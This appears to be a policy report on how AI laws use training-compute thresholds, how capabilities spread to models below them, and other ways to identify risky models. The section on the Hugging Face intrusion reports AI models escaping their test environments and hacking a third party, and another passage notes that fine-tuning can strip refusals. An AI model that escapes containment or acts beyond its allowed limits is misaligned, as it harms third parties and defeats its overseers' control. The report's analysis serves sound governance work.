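# Safeguards against misuse of AI models below compute thresholds

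## Compute thresholds and the models that fall below them

Several laws on artificial intelligence use compute thresholds, set numbers of training operations, to determine which models to oversee. Developers of models above a threshold must test them, publish safety documents or report serious incidents, while models below it carry lighter duties or none. Most existing models fall below the higher thresholds, but some of them can still help a person commit fraud, make sexual abuse imagery, break into a computer network or take a step towards a biological weapon.

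A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse harder, rarer, easier to detect or less harmful. Many safeguards don't depend on measuring compute. A developer can test what a model can do, a provider can check who its users are or filter their requests, and a synthetic DNA company can screen its orders. How much these measures need to cover depends on where the compute thresholds are set and what happens when a model crosses one.

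### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute measures an amount, not a speed, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares it to the distance a car has travelled.

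For a language model, two quantities nearly fix the total. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. The other is the number of tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text. The usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from how training works. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, which gives two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much, which gives four more. The estimate leaves out some smaller costs, and for designs that switch on only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only the active ones.

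A model with 8 billion parameters is small enough to run on a good personal computer. Training it on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. That is roughly 1/14 of a 10^25 FLOP threshold and 1/140 of a 10^26 FLOP threshold. If its developer doubled both the parameters and the text, the compute would quadruple but remain well below both thresholds.

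A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the running time and the share of that speed achieved. Deciding what to include is harder. Published estimates usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a broad body of data. The European Commission's edition of *Recital 111*, part of the preamble to the EU AI Act, also counts fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) and the generation of synthetic training data. California's statute names fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not synthetic data. One model can therefore have several defensible totals. The differences matter little for a model at 7 × 10^23 operations but a good deal for one close to a threshold.

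### The lines and what they trigger

| Law | Line in FLOP | Status in early December 2026 | The 8-billion-parameter example |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | 10^23 (indicative) | Applies | About 7 times over |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 (presumption) | Applies | About 14 times under |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In effect | About 140 times under |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | About 140 times under |
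| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | About 140 times under |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for biological sequence models | Revoked | No longer relevant |

Whether a model is "below the threshold" therefore depends on the law in question. The example model is below California's threshold but above one of the EU's two.

The lower European threshold comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), not from the AI Act itself. The Act defines a general-purpose model by the range of tasks it can perform. The Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, thought it unfeasible to list those tasks and used compute instead. Under its guidelines, a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training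 a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset takes about that much compute; by the formula above, the dataset would be some 17 trillion tokens. The consultation draft had suggested 10^22, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that its examples below 10^23, which were research models from academic groups and non-profits, were unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

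The compute criterion has exceptions both above and below the threshold. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, and a model below the threshold is general-purpose if it can perform many tasks competently.

A provider's obligations at this level are mostly paperwork. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The only requirement that touches on misuse is that the information for those companies must include the model's acceptable use policies. The provider does not have to assess whether the model can help someone do harm.

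Under the European Commission's edition of *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and so to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model (including by deliberately attacking it), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The provider may try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

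A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that would be about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or five trillion tokens of further training, which is far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

California's compute threshold is ten times the EU's upper one. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Anyone who trains one is a frontier developer, and must publish a short transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protect whistleblowers. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including that of affiliates,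 must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments with each release, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their own internal use. The penalty clause, with its cap of $1 million per violation, names only these large developers. The law has been in effect since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026).

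New York and Illinois copied most of this, including both numbers. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours, raises the penalty for repeat violations to $3 million and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Illinois has the same deadline and penalties, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further on verification by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, when the duty to keep a framework also begins. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

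The AI safety act that New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 could apply to models trained with far less than 10^26 FLOP, because it also covered distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the stronger model had to be a frontier model, and the compute for the smaller one had to cost more than $5 million. Amendments that Hochul signed in March 2026 brought the act into line with California's and removed the distillation clause.

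All three state laws also cover only catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a model that commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. The laws therefore don't cover using a frontier model to write scam letters or make sexual images of a classmate. Lowering the compute threshold would extend the laws to more models but not to these harms.

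The American figure of 10^26 comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the high thresholds in the state bills to that order. The order imposed reporting requirements above 10^26 operations, and above only 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. The biological threshold was lower because models of proteins and DNA need far less compute than language models to become useful, and possibly dangerous. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025, and none of the three states restored the biological threshold.

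Few models exceed the higher compute thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated in April 2025 that about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 FLOP and 2 were above 10^26. Its median forecasts for the end of 2028 were 165 and 81, respectively. The 2025 counts are now old and rely on a database of notable models, so they are better treated as rough indications than as complete counts.

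### Why legislators chose compute

Legislators wanted to cover the models with the most dangerous abilities but had no agreed way to measure those abilities. They did have scaling laws, the research finding that a model's prediction errors fall fairly smoothly as its training compute grows. Practical abilities also improve with compute, though less smoothly. A threshold set in FLOP would therefore generally identify the most capable models.

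It would also do so with a number that people can check and that is much harder to dispute than a score on a test of dangerous abilities. A developer can estimate its compute from the size of the model and the dataset. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, adds that outsiders, such as the companies that rent out computing power, might be able to verify the figure without seeing trade secrets.

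Timing also favored compute thresholds. A model's full range of abilities may become clear only after release, as the AI Act's drafters conceded, but a developer has to set aside computing power before training starts. *Recital 112*, another passage from the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives this advance planning as the reason a provider can notify the authorities early. California wrote the same preferences into its procedure for revising SB 53, which requires officials who propose new definitions to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

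A high threshold also spares small developers from regulation. Training a frontier model costs many millions of dollars, so universities, start-ups and hobbyists fall below the threshold without needing a list of exemptions. The California legislature declared that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A lower threshold would soon cover many models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counts more than 200 models above 10^23 FLOP and warns of the load on regulators as well as developers. It also considers a lower general threshold unwarranted because smaller general-purpose models "have not yet posed extreme risks".

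Supporters of compute thresholds have always openly argued for using training compute as a first filter. The Commission's guidelines call it an "imperfect proxy" for capability. Erben and colleagues recommend using thresholds to find the ten or twenty most advanced models at a given time. They advise against using them to track a fixed level of ability, because better algorithms keep lowering the compute that any given ability requires. Used as they recommend, a threshold helps a regulator see where new dangerous abilities are likely to appear first, but provides very little information about which older or smaller models have since gained them.

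California's legislators declared in the opening findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that additional legislation may be needed at that time. The operative part of AGORA's text does little to prepare for this. It encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their non-frontier models but does not require them to. The yearly review of definitions, first due by 1 January 2027, is meant to keep the law aimed at "the frontier of artificial intelligence development", so it seems more likely to raise the compute threshold than to lower it.

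### Misuse, and where a safeguard can act

Misuse is a person's deliberate use of a model to cause harm. The term excludes accidents, such as a medical chatbot giving a patient the wrong dose, and cases where a model acts against the people who operate it. Misuse ranges in severity from a forged invoice to a pathogen, and a small model is often good enough for the lesser harms.

The safeguards available against misuse depend heavily on how a model reaches its users. A hosted model runs on a provider's servers, and users can access it only through them, so the provider can monitor requests, refuse some of them, close accounts and fix weaknesses quickly. An open-weight model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download and run. After a download, the developer cannot see how the model is used or recall the weights, and the user can fine-tune the model to remove its restraints.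 A company can also host an open-weight model and filter requests to that copy, but a determined user can avoid the filter by running a private one.

EU law treats offering a model for download and providing access to it through the provider's servers alike as ways of placing it on the market. Below the systemic-risk tier, however, providers who release their models under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from the documentation duties. The exemption makes sense for transparency, which open release already provides. But it also means that the providers with the least control over misuse after release have the fewest duties to meet beforehand.

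Suppose somebody wants a model's help to obtain a dangerous virus. Long before that person appears, a developer or regulator can identify the model as one that needs safeguards. The provider can then decide who may use the model, or reserve its riskier abilities for people whose identity and purpose it has verified. Terms of use can forbid the project and give the provider grounds to act. A filter can block the request or the answer. The developer can also build safeguards into the weights by keeping dangerous material out of the training data or making the finished model hard to retrain. Distributors, such as model-hosting sites, app stores and payment firms, can refuse to carry the model or an application built on it. The person still needs materials, and a company that makes DNA to order can refuse the sale.

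Identity checks and filters work only when a host runs the model, so they don't apply to a user with a private copy. The terms of use still apply after download as a licence, but nobody monitors whether the user complies. Safeguards built into the weights remain in each copy unless further training removes them. A distributor can slow the spread of copies but cannot recall them. Order screening by DNA synthesis companies differs from all these safeguards because a company can refuse a dangerous order without knowing which model the customer used, or whether they used one.

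## How dangerous capabilities reach models below the threshold

Compute thresholds are fixed in law, but the training compute needed for any given ability keeps falling. A model that no American state law covers can therefore have an ability that only the largest models had a few years ago. Developers can also improve a model in ways that add little to its training compute, and users can improve it further without adding any. Some of these changes give a smaller model a dangerous ability, while others only make an existing model easier to run or redirect.

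### Better algorithms

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) distinguishes two reasons why training a model to a fixed level of performance gets cheaper. Chips improve, so a dollar buys more operations. The price performance of machine-learning chips has doubled about every two years. Algorithms also improve, so a model needs fewer operations to reach the same performance. In image classification, according to research the paper cites, the compute required halved every nine months.

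Cheaper chips let more organisations afford 10^25 operations, but only better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed for a given capability, which can bring it below a legal threshold. Training costs reflect both effects. Training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. In both cases, the cost fell between three- and fourfold a year.

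Suppose the compute needed for some ability falls by a factor r each year. An ability that a developer first reached with C₀ operations comes within reach of C₁ operations after

t = log(C₀ / C₁) / log(r)

years. If r is 3, the step from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP takes log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1 years. If r is 10, it takes one year. The table adds the slower image-classification rate, which is about 2.5-fold a year, and two lower targets.

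| Ability first reached at 10^26 FLOP becomes reachable at | 2.5-fold a year | Threefold a year | Tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 (EU systemic-risk line) | 2.5 years | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| 7.2 × 10^23 (the 8-billion-parameter example) | 5.3 years | 4.5 years | 2.1 years |
| 10^23 (EU general-purpose line) | 7.5 years | 6.3 years | 3 years |

The formula simplifies the history, since algorithmic progress tends to come in separate jumps. The rates also come from labelling photographs and predicting text rather than from dangerous abilities, and the compute needed to plan a cyberattack may fall faster or slower. Even so, a fixed threshold would keep covering a fixed ability only if r were 1, and there is no evidence of that in the record.

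### Distillation

If a stronger model already exists, a developer can use it to train a small, capable model without waiting for better algorithms. This method is called distillation, and the stronger model is called the "teacher" and the smaller one the "student". In ordinary pre-training, the only correct answer at each point in a text is the word that actually came next. A teacher can supply its probabilities for every possible next word, which gives the student much more to learn from in each example.

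Distillation can save a lot of training compute. A 2025 article by the research group Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team gives the early example of DistilBERT. It kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% of the compute used to train the original. Meta later distilled the small and medium-sized versions of Llama 4 from a larger model called Behemoth.

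A developer usually needs control of the teacher model to get its full probabilities, but can also train on its written answers, which anyone with an account can get. Microsoft used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write much of the training material for phi-4, a small model. The compute used to generate such synthetic data came to about a quarter of phi-4's pre-training compute, which Epoch AI calls an extreme case.

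Producing a distilled model takes three amounts of compute: training the student, training the teacher and generating the teacher's outputs. Most rules count only the student's training. Under California's definition, the 8-billion-parameter example from the previous section stays at 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP whether its training text came from web pages or from a model trained with well over 10^26 FLOP. The EU also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data. If a teacher with 200 billion active parameters wrote a trillion tokens, at about two operations per parameter per token, that would add 4 × 10^23 FLOP. This would bring the example model to 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, still about nine times below the systemic-risk threshold. The clause that New York dropped in March 2026 would have covered some of these models based on which model was the teacher.

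Distillation depends on a teacher model. It spreads capabilities that someone has already developed at full cost, and is less likely to produce new ones.

### Reasoning training and longer computation

The same amount of compute also improves a model more in some phases of training than in others. In reasoning training, a developer has a finished language model attempt problems, often ones whose answers a program can check, and adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. The model learns to write out long chains of intermediate steps before it answers.

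Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which was probably made by applying this training to GPT-4o. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest tier of a collection of competition mathematics problems. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training probably used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and thinks that the same amount of further pre-training would have barely changed the scores. These are informed guesses, because OpenAI has published neither the compute figures nor exactly how o1 was derived. Reinforcement learning raised the Chinese model DeepSeek R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, using about a fifth of its base model's pre-training compute.

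California's total includes reasoning training, but the statute counts every operation equally. A model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and a tenth as much reasoning training would total 9.9 × 10^25, just under the 10^26 threshold, even if the reasoning training accounted for most of its skill at hard problems. In 2025 Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while compute for pre-training was growing four- to fivefold a year. If that growth continued for long, reasoning training would push many models over the threshold.

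Some of o1's improvement came from longer computation at the time of use, which no measure of training compute includes. The user of a small open-weight model can let it work for an hour instead of a minute, collect a hundred attempts and keep the best, or connect it to a search engine and a programming environment. OpenAI's o3 scored much higher with tools than without them. These methods probably help more with a harmful task when the user can easily recognise a good attempt. A user can test malicious code by running it, but a novice with a hundred laboratory protocols has no quick way to tell which of them would work.

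Longer computation shifts expense from the developer to the user, who pays for it with each use. That expense is falling quickly. OpenAI charged $120 per million output tokens for GPT-4 in early 2023. By the time it offered GPT-4.1, which does about as well on many tests, the price had fallen roughly 15-fold, according to *Small models, big threats* by the RAND researcher Puri (2026). These are prices for using models, so they can't go directly into the formula for training compute, but they matter more to people who plan to use a model than to people who plan to train one.

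### Fine-tuning and compression

Fine-tuning needs very little compute. Training the 8-billion-parameter example on another ten million tokens takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^7, or 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP, which is less than a millionth of its original training compute. No compute threshold could detect a change that small, yet it can be enough to specialise a model or remove its refusals. Pilz and colleagues note that small language models scoring far below GPT-4 on general tests outperformed it in niches such as finance and coding. A criminal who needs one narrow skill may likewise have little need for a broadly capable model.

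California's law also seems to leave out people who fine-tune somebody else's frontier model. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations of their own on the model. Someone who downloads such a model and retrains it over a weekend uses far less than that.

Compression works differently because it adds no ability to a model. Developers usually store each parameter as a 16-bit number, so a model with 30 billion parameters needs about 60 gigabytes of memory. Quantization, the most common form of compression, rounds the parameters to fewer bits. At 4 bits, the same model takes about 15 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop, normally with some loss of accuracy. Compression doesn't change the training compute, so on a plain reading, a compressed copy of a model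 above a threshold of 10^26 FLOP is still above it. But compression does defeat compute controls that rely on monitoring data centres and restricting exports of advanced chips, because the user no longer needs a data centre or advanced chips to run the model.

### What small models can be used for

Puri tried to measure how far models have shrunk and how much computing power a criminal would need to use them. Puri collected scores for over 5,000 open language models from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Each model's score was its average on six tests, covering areas such as mathematics, reasoning and following instructions. For each date, Puri took the models that beat a given score and recorded the size at the 25th percentile, which keeps one unusually small model from setting the result.

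The model size needed for an average of 35% fell about tenfold in a year. It also fell substantially for the other levels Puri tracked, which ranged from 30% to 50%. Meta's Llama models showed the same trend, with small, medium and large versions all improving over time and converging at around 45%. The paper appeared in January 2026, but Puri consulted many of its online sources in May 2025, so the one-year period probably ended around then.

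By the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, training compute depends on both model size (N) and the amount of training text (D), so a model a tenth the size needs a tenth of the compute only if its developer trains it on the same amount of text. If the developer uses ten times as much text, the smaller model needs as much compute as the larger one. Developers of small models often use far more text per parameter, so Puri's figure is better evidence of which models fit on a laptop than of which fall below a compute threshold.

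The second half of the study estimates what it would take to repeat documented cases of misuse with open models of up to 30 billion parameters. The disinformation case was a network of 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 messages about Brexit in two weeks. For phishing, Puri used a 2015 fraud in which impostors posing as employees cost the networking company Ubiquiti more than $46 million, and assumed about ten emails to each of 1,000 staff. The deepfake case was DeepNude, a 2019 program that turned photographs of clothed people into fake nudes and had over 95,000 downloads in its first week. The study simulated a campaign of about 100,000 such images. For voice cloning, the software had to hold a live conversation by transcribing the victim's words, composing a reply and speaking it in the cloned voice within a second or two.

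Puri ran typical models on a V100, an older data-centre chip from NVIDIA, and measured the operations and memory traffic needed to produce each image, sentence and snippet of speech. Puri then multiplied these by the size of each campaign to get a total. Since nobody knows which settings an attacker would choose, Puri repeated the calculation many times, varying settings such as the number of messages, their length and the size of the model. Puri then widened the resulting ranges tenfold in both directions to allow for more efficient software and for work the simulation had left out, such as researching a victim.

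For every campaign, much of the range of compute estimates fell within what a single V100 or Apple's M2 Ultra desktop chip can do. Ten V100s would cover the highest estimates, and Puri found that they would cost only thousands of dollars second-hand. US export controls did not apply to either chip.

Puri acknowledges that high benchmark scores don't necessarily make a model useful, and that some developers may have tuned their models to the tests. The simulations also assume that models under 30 billion parameters can do the work well enough, which Puri concedes is "not totally proven". Studies that Puri reviews give this assumption some support. Open models with 7 billion parameters were about as persuasive on political questions as many larger ones, and people spotted faces from a small image generator only about 60% of the time, little better than chance. The evidence on phishing is less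 direct, because the model that matched human experts was Anthropic's Claude 3.5. Puri argues that several open models with under 32 billion parameters have since overtaken Claude 3.5 on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes. That is a reason to expect similar results from small models, but the phishing study didn't test them on victims.

The simulations also don't establish the marginal risk, meaning the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do. Neither the 2015 Ubiquiti fraud nor the Brexit accounts used modern language models. In the phishing scenario, the attacker already controls the company email accounts, and gaining that control may well be the hardest part. Puri shows that limited computing power would not stop such an attacker. A simulation is hardly needed to show the same for sexual deepfakes, since the original DeepNude ran on a lightweight model and its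 copies still circulate.

### Why legislators can't simply lower the line

Puri also estimated how much compute five ordinary uses of AI require, and reports that each requires more than any of the harmful campaigns. If so, any compute limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop these ordinary uses.

The numbers in the paper's appendix support a weaker version of this claim. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. At Puri's lowest settings, the Brexit campaign consists of 50,000 posts of 50 tokens each, generated by a model with 2 billion parameters, which takes 10^16 FLOP. At the highest settings, it takes 6 × 10^17 FLOP. The table compares these figures with Puri's estimates for the ordinary workloads.

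| Task | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Transcribing eight hours of calls at a 20-seat call centre | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Screening a day's email for phishing at a 1,000-person company | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Writing the posts for the Brexit-style campaign | 10^16 to 6 × 10^17 |
| Recognising objects during four hours of autonomous driving | 10^16 to 10^17 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10^17 to 10^18 |
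| Training a recommendation engine once | 10^18 to 10^19 |

Two of the five workloads use less compute than the campaign. The estimate for one of them, email screening, contains an arithmetic error. Puri gives 800,000 tokens, but 1,000 employees with 100 emails of 100 tokens each makes ten million. Correcting this raises email screening to about 10^16 FLOP, level with the smallest version of the campaign. The claim that every ordinary workload exceeds every campaign therefore looks too strong, but the two groups clearly overlap, which is enough to support the argument. A V100 running at full speed could perform 10^16 operations in under twenty minutes. A rule strict enough to cover such a small amount of compute would also cover hospitals, car makers and biology departments.

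These figures all concern running a model, whereas the thresholds in the AI Act and SB 53 concern training one. Lowering a training threshold leads to the same problem. A model with 2 billion parameters, the smallest size in the campaign simulations, takes about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP to train on a trillion tokens. That is about an eighth of the EU's lower threshold, less than 1/8,000 of California's, and close to the 10^22 threshold that the European Commission considered and rejected. Image and voice generators can be even smaller. One of the speech models in the studies that Puri cites has fewer than 10 million parameters, and a threshold low enough to include it would also include many models that students train for coursework.

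Lowering the threshold would also come too late for models already in circulation, because people hold private copies and a new duty on developers wouldn't change what those copies can do.

Compute limits still have some value against harms that grow with computing power. Puri accepts that they would hamper mass surveillance or swarms of autonomous drones. The damage from a fraud that needs one convincing voice, or a pathogen that needs one good design, doesn't grow with computing power in the same way.

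### Where new dangerous abilities appear first

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept nearly all of this. Pilz and colleagues argue that greater efficiency both gives more people access to a given level of performance and raises the performance each developer can get for the same money. The companies that spend the most therefore reach new abilities first, and they have usually moved on to something more powerful by the time smaller companies catch up. On this view, most dangerous abilities will first appear in large general-purpose models, though there are exceptions, such as models trained on biological data. Epoch AI criticizes how regulators count compute, but it also expects the most advanced abilities to keep arising "at the top of compute spend".

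If that's right, a threshold gives governments some warning. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz describe a "critical period" between a leading developer discovering a capability and that capability spreading widely, which governments and companies can use to prepare defences. This period is currently short, as the best open-weight models in late 2026, most of them Chinese, are some months behind the strongest hosted models.

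The argument is a conceptual model, not a measurement, and it relies on some convenient assumptions. It assumes that people can use only the models they train themselves, which stops being true once a leading developer releases its weights. It also assumes that developers notice what their models can do. Pilz and colleagues themselves warn that, without rigorous testing, some dangerous abilities may be discovered only after release, when part of the critical period has already passed unused.

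The paper also discusses performance ceilings, which seem to me the most useful part of its model for understanding misuse. Once a classifier reads handwritten digits almost perfectly, further compute adds nothing of practical value, and everyone else catches up. Many common forms of misuse probably have a low ceiling too. A scam message only has to convince its reader, and a fake nude only has to look real. For these harms, the leaders' advantage soon stops mattering, and a regulator learns little by watching the largest models. The case for watching them is much stronger for finding unknown software flaws or designing a weapon, where each gain in ability may make something new possible.

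Even if dangerous capabilities appear first in the models with the most compute, those models may fall below 10^26 FLOP. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP. Claude models are among the strongest in the world, so the models below the line that three states had chosen to mark the frontier included leading ones, not just small models catching up years later. Some may still exceed the EU's systemic-risk line. Anthropic also remains a frontier developer in California as long as it has trained any model above 10^26 FLOP, but the duty to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model doesn't cover models below that figure. A company may still publish reports for those models under its own policy.

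### The Hugging Face intrusion

California's SB 53 did not cover a serious incident in late July 2026, for reasons that a lower compute threshold might not have fixed. Two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their isolated test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face. Citing Politico, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state's position was that the intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That threshold determines which incidents a developer must report and is separate from the compute threshold.

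The models acted outside the limits their operators had set, and no user directed them at Hugging Face, so this was a failure of containment rather than misuse. Identity checks or a ban on hacking in the terms of use would not have prevented it, because those measures restrict users. The case is relevant to misuse only because it shows that a law can target the right developers and still not cover what goes wrong.

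In August OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to frontier models still in training or evaluation. It also asked the state to make developers monitor those models for behavior that could breach a third party's security and expose its confidential information. The state issued its own recommendations in November, after dozens of recent escapes from test environments reported in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations call for baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

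## Ways to pick out risky models without counting compute

When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the state's first frontier AI bill in 2024, he questioned whether the state should choose which models to regulate by the cost and number of computations or "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay published the following month, argued in response that compute thresholds are the best available tool for limiting the burden of regulation. A legislature that abandons them needs another trigger, meaning a rule for deciding which models must have safeguards, and each candidate covers a different set of models.

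Three invented models make the differences easier to see.

- **The undressing model.** Someone working alone downloaded an image generator and fine-tuned it to undress people in photographs. The original generator took 5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, and 200,000 people use the resulting app.
- **The biological model.** A university laboratory trained it on DNA and protein sequences with 5 × 10^23 FLOP and published the weights.
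- **The efficient general model.** A mid-sized company trained it with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and it performs about as well as the leading models. The company earns $200 million a year and spends $400 million on research.

All three fall below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's SB 53.

### Testing what a model can do

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, a specified dangerous task. The evaluator starts with a harm and works back to the steps that usually stop people from causing it. For a cyberattack, one such step is finding a flaw in a program and writing code that exploits it, so the evaluator can give the model a set of flawed programs and count how many it breaks into. Nobody can safely run the real task for a biological weapon, so evaluators use substitutes, such as written questions about laboratory work, or trials that compare novices who have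 the model with novices who have only a search engine. If the result exceeds a level fixed in advance, the developer must add safeguards.

The developer can run the tests itself, hire an outside evaluator or give a government institute access. Testing usually takes place between training and release, but a compute threshold can apply earlier.

The level could be a limit on risk or on capability. The choice came up in 2024, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on AI 800-1, its draft voluntary guidance on misuse. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues advised against deciding whether to release a model by comparing its estimated risk with a maximum probability and severity of harm. They preferred a broader notion of thresholds that includes capability thresholds, which consider both what a model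 can do and whether its safeguards are adequate. A capability threshold is easier to apply because a developer can test a model's abilities but not how many people will try to misuse it.

CDT and Data & Society, two non-profits that commented on the same draft, pointed out that besides a model's capability, misuse depends on who can get the model, what they want, what resources they have and how well society can withstand an attack. Two models with identical scores can pose quite different risks if one requires identity checks and the other is free to download.

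The EU AI Act already allows regulators to classify models by capability as well as compute. It presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP have "high-impact capabilities", but benchmarks and other technical evidence can also establish this. The Act compares a model with the most advanced ones, so the standard rises as those improve. A model that gives competent help with phishing but is two years behind the most advanced models wouldn't meet it.

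### The European Commission's power to designate

The Commission can use its power to designate models below 10^25 FLOP on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who support enforcement of the Act. Annex XIII lists the criteria it must consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training dataset
- training compute, or substitutes such as the cost, duration and energy use of training
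- the types of input and output the model handles
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market
- the number of registered end-users

The annex presumes a high impact on the market once a provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. It gives no other numbers and doesn't rank the criteria. The Commission can therefore respond to a model that nobody foresaw, but a developer can't predict whether the Commission will act. A provider that disagrees can request a reassessment six months after the decision, if it has new reasons.

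This power covers fewer models than the long list suggests. The model must be general-purpose, which rules out the biological model and probably the undressing model too. It must also have capabilities or impact equivalent to those of models in the systemic-risk tier. The natural candidate is a general-purpose model trained with, say, 6 × 10^24 FLOP that matches the leading models because its developer used better algorithms or distilled a stronger model.

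### Training data, users and money

A law can also single out models by their training data, as President Biden's revoked executive order did for biological sequence data. The developer knows what the data are before training starts, and an auditor can inspect them. But a model of plant enzymes and a model of human viruses both learn from biological sequences, so a rule that separated them would have to specify which sequences make a model risky.

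Schuett and colleagues wanted NIST to extend at least parts of its guidance to biological design tools. These tools may not fit the order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model", which covered only models that work across a wide range of contexts. For the same reason, Schuett and colleagues suggested listing image-only models as an example of what the guidance excludes. This would give developers more certainty, but it fits badly with the guidance's aims. According to CDT and Data & Society, the draft's list of misuses included sexual abuse images of children and intimate images made without consent, both of which image generators are an obvious way to produce.

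Counting users measures a model's reach. The provider of a hosted model can count its accounts at any time after release, but nobody can count an open-weight model's users, because one download may serve a single hobbyist or an app with a million customers. User numbers are also a poor guide to harms that need only one capable user, such as the release of a pathogen.

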